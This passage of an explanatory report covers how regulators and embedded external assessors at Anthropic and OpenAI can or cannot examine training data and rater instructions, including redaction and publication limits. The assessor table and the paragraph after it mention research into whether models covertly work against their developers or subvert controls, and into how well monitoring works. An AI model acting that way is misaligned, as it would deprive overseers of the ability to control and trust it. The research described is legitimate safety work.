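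In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed amendments that moved the date by which providers must comply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the duty would not apply to several of the enforcers described earlier. Content moderation and ordinary chatbots are not on the list, and according to the Act's preamble, tax authorities' administrative work should not count as law enforcement.

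Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of each model's training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission's template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but providers mainly have to report broad types of source, such as scraped websites, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. It has no field for the instructions that raters followed. Providers must also give the EU's AI Office confidential documentation on how they obtained and curated their data and what they designed the model to optimise for, which comes closer to covering those instructions.

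China's regulations are more explicit, since they let regulators require a company to explain its labelling rules. But the state is also the enforcer whose preferences those labelling rules carry out, so this check does not protect the public from those preferences.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until governments demand the records, outsiders see only what a company agrees to show them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

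A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that such evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. That wording is broad enough to include preference data and the raters' manual, but METR can see these only if the risk teams' tools give access to them.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls within them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, says customer data are one of these categories. Users' ratings could plausibly count as customer data.

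METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms let it veto the whole review. For that review, METR saw only the company's internal risk report. Deeper access let METR learn more in the later assessment, but it also meant that Anthropic had more to hide. A company might likewise say that releasing its rating manual would help its competitors.

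*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared these evaluators to bank examiners, who have legal powers that METR lacks.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may receive "training and evaluation data" where their task requires it.

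| Assessor | Subject | Training material mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Relevant training data and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well monitoring works | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's work during training |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Transcripts from earlier training runs |
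| Goodfire | The model's internal activity | Training runs, for monitoring and debugging |

Apollo Research is examining whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That requires knowing what the training rewarded, so some training labels fall within scope. But none of the four is tasked with checking whether the ratings favour OpenAI's reputation or revenue.

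The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings.

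Apollo Research can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could especially affect research into where labels came from, because the reason for a change in a rating manual may exist only in the memory of the people who made it. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the assessors might never see the stage of training where the ratings are introduced.

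Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers one way to find out where the labels came from. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it has promised to report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. If it asked for the raters' instructions, including earlier versions, it would either receive them or be able to tell the public that OpenAI had refused.
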